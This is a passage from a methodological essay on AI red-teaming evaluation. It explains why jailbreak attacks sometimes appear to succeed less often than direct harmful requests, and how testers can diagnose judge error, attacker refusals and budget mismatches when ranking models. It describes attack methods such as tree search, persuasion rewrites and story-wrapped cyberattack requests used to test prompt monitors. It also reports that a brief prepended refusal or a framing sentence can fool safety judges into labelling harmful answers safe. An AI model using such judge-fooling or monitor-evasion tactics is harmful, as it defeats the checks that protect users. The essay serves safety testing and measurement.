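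False alarms may have built up during iterative refinement, which ran eight parallel searches of up to 12 rounds each, giving the scorer up to 96 chances per request to make a mistake. Persuasion recast each request only once. Iterative refinement also stopped as soon as the scorer reported a success, so a false alarm could have ended a search that would have succeeded later. In that case, the final 7.66% is too low.

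The panel can remove false alarms, but it can't recover successes the scorer missed. For tree search on Fable 5.1, where the attacker model did the scoring, the panel confirmed 93.8% of the successes that the attacker model flagged. We would expect a rate that high from a scorer that flags only the most obvious successes, and such a scorer probably misses others.

The five judges also differed in strictness. GPT-6 Astra Pro labelled 66.5% of the flagged attempts harmful, and Gemini 3.8 Flash only 20.0%. Gemini agreed with the other four judges on only 53% to 59% of attempts, while those four agreed with one another on 81% to 89%. The number of votes required can therefore change the order of the models, as the combined results for tree search and persuasion show.

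| Target model | One vote (%) | Two votes (%) | Three votes (%) | Four votes (%) | All five votes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4.45 | 4.13 | 3.53 | 2.72 | 0.82 |
| Opus 4.8 | 10.39 | 9.91 | 8.68 | 5.76 | 1.37 |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.91 | 9.75 | 9.35 | 8.19 | 4.11 |

Fable 5 is the safest model at every threshold. Opus 4.8 is the least safe if one or two votes are enough to count an answer as harmful, and Fable 5.1 is the least safe if three or more are needed. The answers are the same in every column, so Opus 4.8 must have given more answers than Fable 5.1 that only one or two judges considered harmful.

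A strict panel can still be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found several kinds of request on which judges agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong. Franco has not had people check the panel's verdicts at scale, but he read a small sample of the unanimous ones. About a fifth of the answers opened with a refusal or a warning and then supplied the harmful content. The panel was right to count these as unsafe, but a rule based on refusal phrases, or a person who read only the first lines, would have labelled them safe.

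### Error rates that cannot fit the benchmark

Maple and colleagues deserve credit for publishing their judge's error rates, which most benchmarks don't do. They compared the judge, an ensemble of language models, with human labels for 859 responses. It missed 16.4% of the harmful responses and flagged 37.9% of the harmless ones, so its TPR was 83.6% and its FPR was 37.9%. With these values, the formula becomes

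measured rate = 0.836a + 0.379(1 − a) = 0.379 + 0.457a

The lowest possible value is 37.9%, when no response is harmful. But the benchmark measured 11.08% for direct requests and 18.65% under attack. With these error rates, those results would require true rates of −59% and −42%, which is impossible, so the published error rates can't hold for the benchmark's own responses.

If the judge flags harmful responses at least as often as harmless ones, its false positive rate can't exceed the measured rate. That would mean it wrongly flagged, on average, at most 18.65% of harmless responses under attack and at most 11.08% of harmless responses to direct requests. These limits are less than half and less than a third of the published figure, respectively.

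The most likely explanation is that the two sets contain different kinds of harmless response. A flat refusal is easy to recognise, and the judge has a separate step for detecting refusals. A long answer that never quite helps is much harder to classify. The labelled responses came from only 15 prompts, sent to 12 models under ten attacks, and may have included fewer flat refusals. The labels may also contain errors. Nine people labelled the first 40 responses and agreed closely, with a reliability of 0.88, but one person labelled the other 819.

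Maple and colleagues also used the labelled set to choose among candidate judges. That usually makes the chosen judge's error rates look too low, so it can't explain why the published FPR is too high.

This means that nobody can use the published error rates to correct the benchmark's results, but it doesn't show that the judge was accurate or that the benchmark's rates are wrong. Whether the judge caused the negative resilience gaps is also unknown. A small difference between its error rates on direct requests and on attacks would be enough to produce one. If 10% of the answers were truly harmful both with and without an attack, and the judge wrongly flagged 3% of the harmless answers to direct requests but 1% of those under attack, the measured gap would be −1.8 points.

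The errors could also have worked in the other direction. Maple and colleagues report that answers to jailbreaks are harder to judge and that their judges tend to flag too much. If false alarms were more common under attack, they made the attacks look more successful than they were, and the true gaps are even more negative. If the judge instead mostly missed harmful content in disguised answers, its errors could account for some or all of the gaps. The benchmark grades each model against a reference model, which cancels errors that are the same everywhere, but Maple and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's errors may differ between attacks and between conditions.

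### Judges that refuse to judge

A judge with safety training may refuse to label a response. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a Portuguese-language model, describes this happening in an ordinary quality test. The judge, a Claude model, refused to score two of the six safety questions, whatever the answer was. The software left them out of the average without a warning, so the safety score covered only four questions.

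In that case the refusals depended on the question, so they would affect a direct request and an attack equally if the judge saw the same original request each time. The comparison would lose some requests, probably the most severe ones, but neither side would gain an advantage.

The order can reverse if the judge refuses mainly when given a harmful answer, and does so more often under attack. Suppose an attack truly succeeds on 15% of requests, and the judge refuses to label half of the harmful answers but none of the harmless ones. If the software counts a judge's refusal as a safe response, the measured success rate is 7.5%. If it drops those responses, the rate is 7.5 out of 92.5, or 8.1%. Either way, the attack has a lower measured success rate than direct requests would if they succeeded 10% of the time and the judge labeled every response.

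There is little published data on how often this happens in jailbreak tests. *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety dataset for African languages, found that many models' own safety training made them less suitable as safety judges, especially in low-resource languages. Mu avoided the problem by using a judge model without the usual restrictions.

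## How can a tester find the cause?

The causes described so far leave different traces, so a tester who has saved the prompts, responses and labels can often tell them apart. No published procedure seems to cover all of them for language models. The steps below go roughly from least to most work. The first three use existing records, the fourth needs new labels, and the others usually need new responses from the target.

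| Step | What the tester compares | Result and likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Match the definitions | The denominator, scoring rule and budget behind each rate | The inversion disappears once both rates use the same rules: mismatched scoring |
| 2. Read the attacker's logs | Real attacks against refusals and empty or off-topic prompts | Many requests never reached the target: the attacker held back |
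| 3. Test the paired difference | Requests that succeeded only directly against those that succeeded only under attack | The split is close to even: chance may be enough |
| 4. Judge the saved responses again | The old labels against a second judge and human labels | The order changes: judge error |
| 5. Resample the direct request | Both methods at the attack's budget | The gap closes: unequal tries |
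| 6. Attack with harmless requests | Refusals with and without the attack | Refusals rise: the target refuses the attack's form |
| 7. Encode harmless tasks | Accuracy with and without the encoding | Accuracy falls: the target doesn't understand |
| 8. Repeat the whole run | The old result against new seeds, then another attacker model | New seeds remove the inversion: luck. Only a new attacker removes it: the first one was weak or unwilling |

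An inversion can have several causes, so a positive result at one step is no reason to skip the others.

### What the existing records can settle

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that success rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities worth comparing and measure those quantities accurately. Their example is a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. More data would not make that comparison fair. A tester makes the same mistake by scoring direct requests on the best of ten responses and an attack on its last response. Recalculating both rates by the same rule from the saved labels takes almost no extra work.

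Next, the tester can check the attacker's logs. Owiredu-Ashley's software stores the attacker's prompt, the target's reply and every judge's score for each round, and flags rounds in which the attacker refused. Without that flag, the tester has to search for refusals. *Beyond Fixed and Dynamic Prompts* (2025) describes a search for "sorry", "apologize" and "unable" in the output of a model that was writing jailbreaks. The search missed some refusals and wrongly flagged other outputs, partly because some jailbreak templates already contained those words, so people checked the borderline cases.

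A keyword search can't identify fluent prompts that no longer convey the original request, so the tester has to read a sample and judge whether a full answer to each prompt would satisfy that request.

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind checked for this problem when scoring attacks. To test monitors that screen incoming prompts, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro hide requests for help with cyberattacks inside stories. The rewriting could have made a malicious request harmless, and a monitor that lets a harmless request through has not failed. They therefore counted an attack as successful only if it passed the monitor and drew a response at least as harmful as the one a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request.

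This check removes false successes, but it doesn't explain failures. When a rewritten prompt draws a harmless answer, either the rewrite lost the harmful request or the target's safety training prevented a harmful answer. A tester could tell which by sending the same prompt to a version of the target without safety training. If that version's answer is also harmless, the rewrite is probably at fault. Outsiders rarely have such a version of a commercial model, but an open model that seldom refuses could be a rough substitute.

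Before spending money on new labels or responses, the tester should run McNemar's test on the requests where the weaker and stronger attacks had different outcomes. If those requests split almost evenly between the two attacks, testing more requests will be more useful than searching for causes. A very uneven split makes chance an unlikely explanation but doesn't identify the cause.

### Judging the saved responses again

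A second judge should label the same responses as the first. Otherwise, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, the comparison between the judges is unfair. The tester should shuffle the responses from both methods together and hide which method produced each one.

The judge needs the original request but not the attack prompt. *SoK* (2026) defines a successful jailbreak by the original request because an attack may change a prompt so much that a judge can't match the answer to the original intent. Maple and colleagues also give their judge the original request. Withholding the attack prompt also helps blind the judge to the attack, although a response written in cipher or in character may still reveal it.

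Surface features can mislead a judge even when the harmful content is clearly visible. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) added fixed sentences before or after 300 harmful responses and 300 refusals, leaving the original text unchanged. They compared the verdicts of eight judges with and without the additions. Placing a brief refusal before a harmful answer changed 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe". When GPT-4o-mini judged the same unaltered response three times, its verdicts differed only 0.5% of the time. Adding the same refusal changed only 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts.

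An error of this size could cause an inversion if attacks make the target add such sentences more often.

Running the same judge again does little to correct its errors. Llama Guard 4, a moderation model, changed 12.3% of its correct verdicts when a sentence presented the answer as course material, and nearly all of those changes persisted over three repeats. A different judge or a better rubric may help more. Prompting GPT-4o-mini to ignore tone and grade only the content cut its error from 19.9% to 1.7%. The largest effects came from sentences written to mislead the judge, so ordinary responses probably cause fewer errors.

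Two judges can still miss the same harm, so the tester also needs human labels for a sample of responses from each method. The sample must include responses the judge rated safe, because checking only the flagged ones can't reveal missed harm. In Zhou and colleagues' human check, one annotator knew neither the hypothesis nor which verdicts had changed, but labelled only 40 of the 145 items.

The tester should use more labels than harmful and harmless. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) puts refusals and incoherent answers in separate categories. If most failed attacks end in refusals, the tester should check whether the model is refusing because of the attack's form. If most end in incoherent answers, a comprehension test is more promising.

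### Sending the target something new

Nguyen and colleagues recommend running direct requests with the same number of tries and the same generation settings as the attack, alongside a single-try baseline. If the direct requests originally had more tries than the attack, the tester can often drop the extra tries from the saved results instead of running the requests again. If they had fewer, matching the number of tries will usually make the inversion larger.

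Repeated runs of an adaptive attack provide another baseline. Kramár and colleagues ran theirs 20 times on each of 100 requests. They used the share of first turns that succeeded on each request to calculate how often at least one of ten independent first turns would have worked. They could then tell, without further queries, whether the attacker was learning anything from the target's replies.

To check whether a model is refusing the form of an attack rather than the request inside it, the tester applies the same attack to harmless requests and compares how often the model refuses them with and without the attack. Harmful requests alone can't show this. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, for example, retraining the detector to ignore the jailbreak template did not change the attack success rate.

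The harmless requests should match the harmful ones in topic and format, or the comparison may measure those differences instead. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) placed such pairs inside the same role-based prompts. Two pairs were defective because one supposedly harmless request was still harmful and another was malformed. Removing both pairs changed no result by more than 0.81 percentage points, but nobody independently validated the others. In a smaller set, a few defective harmless requests could make it look as if the model was refusing because of the prompt's form when it had a sensible reason to refuse. Sending every harmless request to the target model in plain form first would catch some of these defects.

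The comprehension test uses harmless tasks with answers the tester can check. Zhu and colleagues examined transcripts of three jailbroken Claude models answering science questions and found that success at decoding was strongly correlated with correct answers (r = 0.79). A loss of accuracy is therefore a reasonable sign that the target can't read the prompt.

The choice of task matters, however. Across all the models Zhu and colleagues tested, jailbroken models lost 21.8% of their original accuracy on the benchmark that needed the most reasoning, but only 12.0% on the one that needed the least. A test of simple facts may therefore miss a problem that would spoil a long technical answer. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question, including telling the model to decode the text first, and kept the best result. That suits their aim of estimating what a determined attacker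 could get, but a tester who wants to know why a particular attack failed should keep its exact format.

A harmless task can't show what happens after an attack overcomes a refusal, because the model doesn't refuse it. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) therefore uses models trained to refuse easily checked questions in subjects such as mathematics. A correct answer then shows that the attack got past the refusal and left the model able to do the task. This method requires a specially trained model, so it is practical mainly for developers and for testers of open models.

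### Repeating the run

When repeating the whole run, the tester should change the seeds first and the attacker model second. Changing both at once would leave it unclear which one mattered.

The new attacker model should not be one of the targets, since an attack developed on a model may work unusually well against it. Maple and colleagues found after their run that one attack had used Qwen2.5-7B to write its prompts, and that the same model was among the targets. They calculated how much this overlap could have affected the model's unsafe rate instead of repeating the run. The attack supplied about one eleventh of the responses under attack. If the model's unsafe rate under attack was R, removing that attack could lower it by at most (1 − R)/10, or eight percentage points when R is 20%. This would not have changed the model's grade. A tester should try a calculation like this before repeating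 a run.

### A worked case

In an invented test of a chatbot, 24 of 200 harmful requests succeed when made directly (12%), and 14 succeed under an adaptive attack (7%). Nine succeed both ways, so 15 succeed only when made directly and five only under attack. The exact McNemar test gives p = 0.041, so chance is a fairly unlikely explanation for the whole gap.

Both rates are the share of requests that got at least one harmful response. But each direct request got ten responses, while the attack could get at most five per request.

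In the logs, the tester finds 40 requests on which the attacker model refused in every round, and which the software recorded as safe. Direct requests succeeded on four of these, which adds to the gap even though the target never faced an attack on them. The tester excludes all 40 for both methods. On the remaining 160 requests, there are 20 direct successes and 14 under attack.

To check the effect of the budget, the tester keeps only the first five responses to each direct request. Five of the 20 successes disappear because their only harmful responses came later. The direct requests now lead 15 to 14.

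To check for judge error, people who don't know which method produced each response review all the remaining successes and reject two from each method. For each method, they also randomly choose 50 requests that the judge counted as failures and read every response to them. They find no missed harm among the direct requests, but under attack they find two requests that the judge should have counted as successes. If that 4% rate holds for all 146 apparent failures under attack, the judge missed about six.

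| After correcting for | Direct successes | Attack successes | Lead for direct requests | Change in lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 of 200 | 14 of 200 | 10 | |
| Attacker refusals | 20 of 160 | 14 of 160 | 6 | −4 |
| Budget | 15 of 160 | 14 of 160 | 1 | −5 |
| Judge error | 13 of 160 | about 18 of 160 | −5 | −6 |

The corrections total 15 requests, more than the original gap of ten, so the attack is now ahead.

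That new lead is weak evidence. The estimate of six missed successes comes from two cases in a sample of 50, and its 95% interval runs from about two to 20, so the attack's corrected total could be anywhere from 14 to 32. The sample of 50 direct failures contained no missed harm, but there could still be up to about ten cases among all 145, which would put the total for direct requests between 13 and 23. Even if every label were correct, a lead of 18 to 13 would be only three percentage points, with a margin of error of about six and a half points either way if the outcomes were independent.

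The tester can say that the evidence no longer supports the original inversion, but not that the attack works better than asking directly. Any more money would be best spent labeling more of the apparent failures under attack, since they contribute most of the uncertainty. The tester can postpone the harmless controls unless the inversion returns. The tester still needs an attacker that will attempt the 40 refused requests.

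### Counting each correction once

The table would be wrong if the tester had estimated each correction separately and added them up. Suppose five of the 24 original direct successes were false alarms. One was on a request that the attacker refused, two were on requests that dropped out when the budget was cut, and the other two are the ones in the table. Subtracting all five after the other corrections would leave ten direct successes instead of 13, because three requests would be removed twice.

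Correcting for missed successes requires similar care. Applying the 4% rate to all 186 original failures under attack would add about seven successes instead of six, and some of those seven would be on requests that nobody attacked. The safest method is to correct the record of each request and recount after every step.

The order of the corrections affects how much each one seems to explain. If the tester had corrected the judge's errors first, those errors would have accounted for nine requests, and refusals and budget for three each. The final count would still be 13 to 18, so the total is more meaningful than the individual shares.

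### When a correction creates a new bias

Dropping refused attacks can leave only the easy requests, because the attacker model is likely to refuse the most severe ones. In the worked case, removing the 40 refused requests from the attack's results but not from the direct results would raise the attack's rate from 7% to 8.75%. That rate would be closer to the 12% for direct requests, but the two rates would cover different requests.

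Removing the same requests from both sides makes the comparison fair, but only for requests the attacker was willing to handle. The tester can quickly check whether the refused requests differ from the others by comparing the direct success rates of the two groups. Here the rates are 10% and 12.5%, which gives little reason to think the groups differ. If they were 1% and 15%, the remaining requests would not represent the full set well. Similar direct rates don't guarantee that the attack would have worked equally well on both groups, so the tester should also publish the result with refusals counted as failures.

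Maple and colleagues replace invalid or incomplete attack prompts with valid ones from another attack in the same category. This keeps every request in the test, but the category's score then depends partly on which attack happened to fail on which requests. Replacement is reasonable for scoring a category, but it would make a single attack harder to investigate.

A tester who expects the stronger attack to win may respond to a loss by changing the attacker model, its instructions and its settings until the attack wins. If it had won the first time, the tester would probably have stopped and missed any errors that favoured the attack. Kramár and colleagues used an automated search to improve their attacker's instructions, which raised its success rate on a single turn from 20% to 26%. That was a legitimate attempt to build a better attack, but a gain of six percentage points from tuning could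 easily hide a small inversion. Even after this tuning, repeating the improved first turn still worked better than letting the attacker adapt.

The tester should therefore choose fixes in advance where possible, develop them on a separate set of requests, and test the final version once on new requests. Applying the same checks to some results without an inversion would show how often those results contain the same errors.

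### Diagnostic methods for image attacks

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) gives the closest published procedure, which is for attacks that use gradients. It describes six warning signs and the order in which to check them. Before running the full attack, the tester checks on a small sample that the gradients exist and are stable. After the run, the tester looks for three problems: the attack found a working example but returned a different one, it stopped while it was still improving, or it fooled a substitute model but not the real target. If the attack still fails without explanation, the tester tries again on a small sample with no limit on distortion.

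The first of the three problems after the run is the image version of judging only an attacker's last answer. Pintor and colleagues found it in standard attacks in the four most widely used Python libraries for this work, which suggests that testers of language models should check for it early too. Their procedure also puts small-sample checks that need little compute before runs that need much more. But it has no steps for an attacker that refuses or a judge that misreads an answer, because neither problem arises when a program changes pixels and the correct label is known. Pintor and colleagues also warn that an attack may be too weak even if none of the signs appears.

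Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test the attack directly by planting a weakness for it to find. They replace the defended network's last layer with a two-way classifier, trained so that at least one image within the permitted distance of each original gets the wrong label. An attack that can't find these images is too weak to support a claim of robustness. To check that the test isn't too easy, they also try about as many random images as the attack does.

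The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defences failed this test. Later attacks had already broken nine of the 11, and Zimmermann and colleagues showed that stronger attacks broke the other two.

In a similar test for language models, a tester would run the attack on a model with a known weakness. If the attack fails there too, the attacker or the scoring is probably at fault. The model should refuse the same requests when they are made without the attack, because almost any attack would seem to work on a model that answers everything. With a small open model, this test could take much less compute than repeating the whole run, so it would make sense to do it right after checking the attacker's logs.

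## What does an inversion say about rankings of attacks and models?

An inversion that survives these checks shows that the stronger attack was not the worst case for that target. A confirmed harmful answer proves that the target can produce one, and Chouldechova and colleagues describe this use of red-teaming as an existence proof. A failed attack doesn't rule out such an answer, because another attempt might succeed.

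According to Kaur, if a tester reproduces a harmful output using a procedure with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the odds that the model is capable of that output increase by a factor of about 20 (1/0.05). When harmful answers are rare, a clean result hardly changes those odds, because even a capable model would usually give a clean result. Kaur also points out that a clean result on one mix of prompts puts no upper bound on the harm rate for a different mix, unless there is some reason to think the two are alike.

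An inversion also gives a minimum for how many breakable cases the stronger attack missed. In the invented chatbot test, with three successes in common, the two methods together broke 14 of 100 cases. The adaptive attack broke only five of those, so it missed at least nine and may have missed many more.

### Counting a request as broken if any attack works

A union score counts a request as broken if any attack in a set succeeds on it. Adding a stronger attack can't lower this score, because requests already counted as broken stay counted as long as their labels don't change. One attack in the set may still succeed on fewer requests than direct requests do, but including it won't make the target look safer.

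A developer looking for weaknesses may also do better to rank attacks by how many new successes each adds to the union. An attack that succeeds on 30% of requests adds nothing if other attacks already succeed on all of those requests. The chatbot's adaptive attack succeeded on only 5%, but two of its five successes were new. An attack that succeeds less often than the plain request may therefore still be worth keeping.

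However, union scores require more tries, and false alarms build up as they do under a best-of-K rule. If a tester sends each request directly and under 11 attacks, and the judge independently flags 2% of harmless answers, a model that never gives a harmful answer will appear to fail on about 22% of requests.

A union score is also a poor measure of typical risk. A score of 60% could come from one attack that works on 60% of requests, or from 12 attacks that each work on a different 5%. Someone who copies a single jailbreak from the internet is much more dangerous in the first case.

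### Two conditions for comparing success rates

If one attack scores 65% and another 40%, the first did better on that test. Calling it the better attack in general also makes a claim about untested requests and about what "better" means. That claim has to meet two conditions, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence (the rates estimate quantities worth comparing) and measurement validity (the test measures those quantities accurately).

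To meet the coherence condition, a tester has to specify what counts as success, which population of requests the sample represents, what access and resources the attacker has, and how several tries combine into one result. Together these choices define the true success probability that the attack success rate (ASR) is meant to estimate.

A ranking of attacks should keep the requests, the target and the definition of success the same and vary only the attack. The comparison of 392 plain responses with one response to a gradient-based attack was incoherent because the rule for combining tries changed along with the attack. The ranking is valid only if the judge is about equally accurate on each attack. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that attacks which add nonsense text may confuse the target into giving rambling answers that some judges mistake for harmful ones. Those errors would move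 such attacks up the ranking.

A ranking of models should use the same attack on every model. An adaptive attack sends each model different prompts, but the comparison can still be coherent if every model faces the same procedure with the same budget. A gradient-based attack is harder to keep the same, because the tester can run it directly on an open model but has to attack a closed model with prompts developed on some other model. A ranking that mixes direct and transferred attacks may make closed models look safer simply because the attacker knows less about them.

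Developers may also count different things. Kaur gives the example of Claude 2's model card, where Anthropic reported harmful answers on four of 328 prompts, or 1.2%. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, so the share of harmful responses could be anywhere from 0.24%, if one response to each of the four prompts was harmful, to 1.2%, if all five were. A rival model reported to give harmful answers in 0.8% of its responses could therefore be safer or less safe than Claude 2.

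Test conditions sometimes differ on purpose. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety ranking that tests closed models through their developers' own services and open models locally, without safety classifiers. This makes sense for measuring what a motivated attacker could get, since anyone can run an open model without classifiers. It would be a poor way to compare how well developers trained their models.

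The validity of a model ranking depends on the judge being equally accurate on every target. Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that attack success rates fall as targets write longer answers, possibly because the judge's errors vary with length. They also cite evidence that judge models favour their own outputs. They recommend publishing the judge's accuracy separately for each target and each attack.

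### How firm is the order of three Claude models?

Franco ran tree search and persuasion on the same 7,826 requests against three Claude models, so the two attacks can be ranked. The last two rows of the table exclude prompts for which the model returned nothing.

| Success rate (%) | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both attacks combined | 2.72 | 5.76 | 8.19 |
| Tree search | 5.02 | 8.52 | 8.75 |
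| Persuasion | 0.42 | 3.00 | 7.63 |
| Tree search, answered prompts only | 9.7 | 10.1 | 12.1 |
| Persuasion, answered prompts only | 0.7 | 3.1 | 9.5 |

Fable 5.1, the newest model, did worst. The combined rate is the unweighted average of the rates for the two attacks. The models rank in the same order under both, so giving one attack more weight wouldn't change the ranking.

Ranking the models by a union score, the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded, might change the order, though. Franco doesn't report how many requests both attacks succeeded on, but the union score must be between 5.0% and 5.4% for Fable 5, 8.5% and 11.5% for Opus 4.8, and 8.8% and 16.4% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5 has the lowest score whatever the overlap. Opus 4.8 could have the highest, even though each attack succeeded less often on it than on Fable 5.1, if the two attacks succeeded on mostly different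 requests for Opus 4.8 and mostly the same ones for Fable 5.1.

Opus 4.8 gave 1,315 confirmed harmful answers and Fable 5.1 gave 1,282, but comparing these totals would be misleading because Opus 4.8 faced four families of attack and Fable 5.1 faced only two.

Missing replies explain most of Fable 5's lead under tree search. Across both attacks, the reply rates were 91.0% for Opus 4.8 and 56.1% for Fable 5. For tree search alone, the success rates imply reply rates of about 84% for Opus 4.8, 52% for Fable 5 and 73% for Fable 5.1. Among answered prompts, the difference between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 could be due to chance, while Fable 5.1 remains a little worse. Under persuasion, the three models still differ widely, which Franco considers the main finding of the comparison.

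Which rates to use depends on the purpose of the ranking. A company choosing a model benefits from a missing reply as much as from a refusal, so it should use the rates for all prompts if its users will get the same filters. A researcher who wants to know how a model behaves once it engages with an attack will prefer the rates for answered prompts. But those rates come from a different set of prompts for each model. If the prompts Fable 5 left unanswered were the most dangerous, its 9.7% comes from an easier set than the 10.1% for Opus 4.8. Comparing only the prompts that all three models answered would be fairer.

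### What the change of attacker does to the comparison

Fable 5.1 may look worse partly because Franco attacked it with a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B instead of Qwen3-32B. He gives three reasons to doubt that this explains the whole difference.

He argues that a better attacker should help both attacks about equally, whereas the gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 is very large under persuasion and "exactly zero" under tree search among answered prompts. His own figures contradict the claim of zero, since the tree search rates are 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1, a difference probably too large to be chance. The gap is still much larger under persuasion, where Fable 5.1's rate is about 14 times Fable 5's, compared with 1.2 times under tree search. But there is little reason to expect a better attacker to help both attacks equally. Persuasion gets only one rewrite, so the attacker's writing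 skill may matter much more than in tree search, which can recover from a bad prompt.

Franco also notes that tree search succeeded less often on child-safety requests against Fable 5.1 (5.5%) than against Fable 5 (10.2%), and a stronger attacker shouldn't make a target safer. This is good evidence that Fable 5.1 improved on those requests, but the new attacker could still have helped a lot on others. His last reason is that the two attackers are similar in size and come from the same family, but he switched because the older one was no longer the strongest available.

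To explain the whole difference between the two Fable models, the new attacker would have to succeed three times as often as the old one against the same target, and 18 times as often under persuasion. To explain the difference between Fable 5.1 and Opus 4.8, it would have to succeed only 1.4 times as often. That is quite plausible, because success depended strongly on the attacker's capability in the experiments by Panfilov and colleagues.

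Fable 5 is therefore probably safer than Fable 5.1 under these attacks, although the size of the difference is uncertain. Franco says much the same and adds that attacking Fable 5 again with the newer model would settle the question. The comparison between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 doesn't have this problem because both faced the same attacker.

The order also depends on the type of harm, as these combined rates for both attacks show:

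| Type of request | Fable 5 (%) | Opus 4.8 (%) | Fable 5.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 0.28 | 9.24 | 1.17 |
| Child safety | 5.15 | 10.78 | 5.02 |
| Criminal and economic | 1.7 | 8.2 | 13.5 |

Narrower groups of requests differ even more. Fable 5.1 failed on 45.6% of attempts involving psychological manipulation, the highest rate in the study. Fable 5 had the highest failure rate of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%. A benchmark with a different mix of requests could easily produce a different overall ranking.

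### Sending every model the same prompts

One remedy is to fix the attack prompts in advance. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) ran four attacks on four small open models, using 200 harmful requests, and collected the resulting prompts. They selected the 500 that broke the most of those models and sent the same 500 to every model they wanted to compare. On ten other models, these prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time on average, compared with 53.1% for 500 prompts picked at random from the same collection.

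With a fixed set of prompts, an attacker model can't refuse, lose its goal or have a lucky run against one target but not another. The test is also cheaper, since the expensive attacks run only once. But the prompts don't adapt to the target, so a model that resists all 500 may still be vulnerable to an attack designed for it. Zhang and colleagues say their method doesn't replace red-teaming. Developers may also train on the prompts once they are public, although testers can repeat the process to make a new set.

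Zhang and colleagues found little sign that a fixed set favours models that differ from the ones used to build it. When they rebuilt the set without using any Llama models, the success rate on Llama 3.1 70B fell only from 93.8% to 93.6%.

However, choosing the strongest prompts made the ranking less clear. With the set that succeeded 81.8% of the time, the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap for 32 of the 45 pairs of models. A selection that spread the prompts more evenly over the 200 requests succeeded 73.3% of the time and separated 38 pairs. When most prompts break most models, the models' scores differ less, which makes them harder to rank. The best attack for finding a model's weaknesses may therefore be poor for ranking models, as may a union score that comes close to 100% for every model.

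### Grading against a reference model

Another remedy is to grade each system relative to a reference system. In version 0.5 of the jailbreak benchmark, for example, "Very Good" means somewhat better than the reference system, according to MLCommons. But even errors that affect every system equally don't always cancel completely in the comparison.

Suppose a grade depends on the ratio between a model's unsafe rate and the reference's, and the true rates are 10% and 5%. If the judge misses 40% of harmful answers from both, it measures 6% and 3%, and the ratio is still two. If it catches all the harmful answers but wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones from both, it measures 14.5% and 9.75%, and the ratio falls to about 1.5. If the judge misreads only one model's style, that error also affects the grade.

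A relative grade can itself produce an inversion. Suppose a model and the reference both give unsafe answers to 10% of direct requests, and an attack raises the model's rate to 12% and the reference's to 20%. The attack makes the model less safe, but the model's grade improves because the reference's rate rose more. The tester can avoid this by always comparing the model with the reference's rate on direct requests, but then any errors the judge makes only on answers to attacks will no longer cancel out.

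### Reporting the budget

A single success rate also doesn't show how much effort the attacker needed. The ranking of two attacks can reverse as the budget grows, so a tester should publish success rates at several budgets. Model rankings can reverse too, since the model that is safer after one try may be less safe after a hundred.

Some public rankings already state a budget. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that one attempt breaks each of 54 models on requests about chemical and biological weapons. In its public competition in November 2026, break rates per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Because these rates are for single attempts, they don't show how the models would compare after many.

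FAR.AI instead ranks models by cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for less than $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. For those two, the result is only a lower bound on the cost, and a better attacker might find a cheaper method. Still, a price is easier for a buyer to interpret than a percentage, and it combines the number of tries with the cost of making them.

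### How stable are rankings of models?

People have to choose a model even if no ranking meets every condition. Artificial Analysis publishes its index to help them choose. The index combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones, because otherwise a model that refused everything would come first. A rough ranking is useful for choosing a model if the large differences persist when the test changes.

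The order of the models seems fairly stable when only the prompts change. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt their benchmark in five ways, such as leaving out a family of models or excluding every prompt in the original set. In each rebuilt version, between one and four of the 45 pairs of models changed order. But these versions used the same kinds of attack and the same judge, so they don't show what would happen if either changed.

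In Cisco's tests, which varied the attack more, Conley and Chang used five strategies for adaptive conversations. Averaged over all 15 models, the strategies' success rates ranged from 20.0% to 29.9%, but within each strategy, the rates for the most and least vulnerable models differed by 80 to 89 percentage points. The choice of model therefore mattered much more than the choice of strategy, and the version of Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning did badly against all five.

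The order of the models was less stable between single prompts and conversations. Conley and Chang discuss both rates for nine models, and 13 of the 36 pairs change order. Most of those 13 include at least one of Amazon's three Nova models. Among the other six models, two of 15 pairs change order. The nine include the models with the largest shifts, so the two orders may agree better across all 15 models.

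Settings can matter as much as the choice of model. Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of attacks in conversations from 88.3% to 43.5%. A ranking that lists the model without its reasoning setting would be badly wrong for anyone using the other setting.

Apart from Franco's vote thresholds, there is less evidence on judges. Changing the threshold left Fable 5 in first place but swapped the other two models. Readers often can't check whether a small difference between models means anything. In nine public safety documents from developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials.

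A ranking could reflect this uncertainty by putting one model above another only if the order holds for every attack, budget and judge tested, and leaving the rest tied. On Franco's overall figures, Fable 5 would come first and the other two would tie. A buyer choosing between those two would learn more from the rates for the requests their product is likely to receive. For a coding tool, for instance, the cybersecurity rates of 9.24% against 1.17% favour Fable 5.1, although it has the worst overall score.
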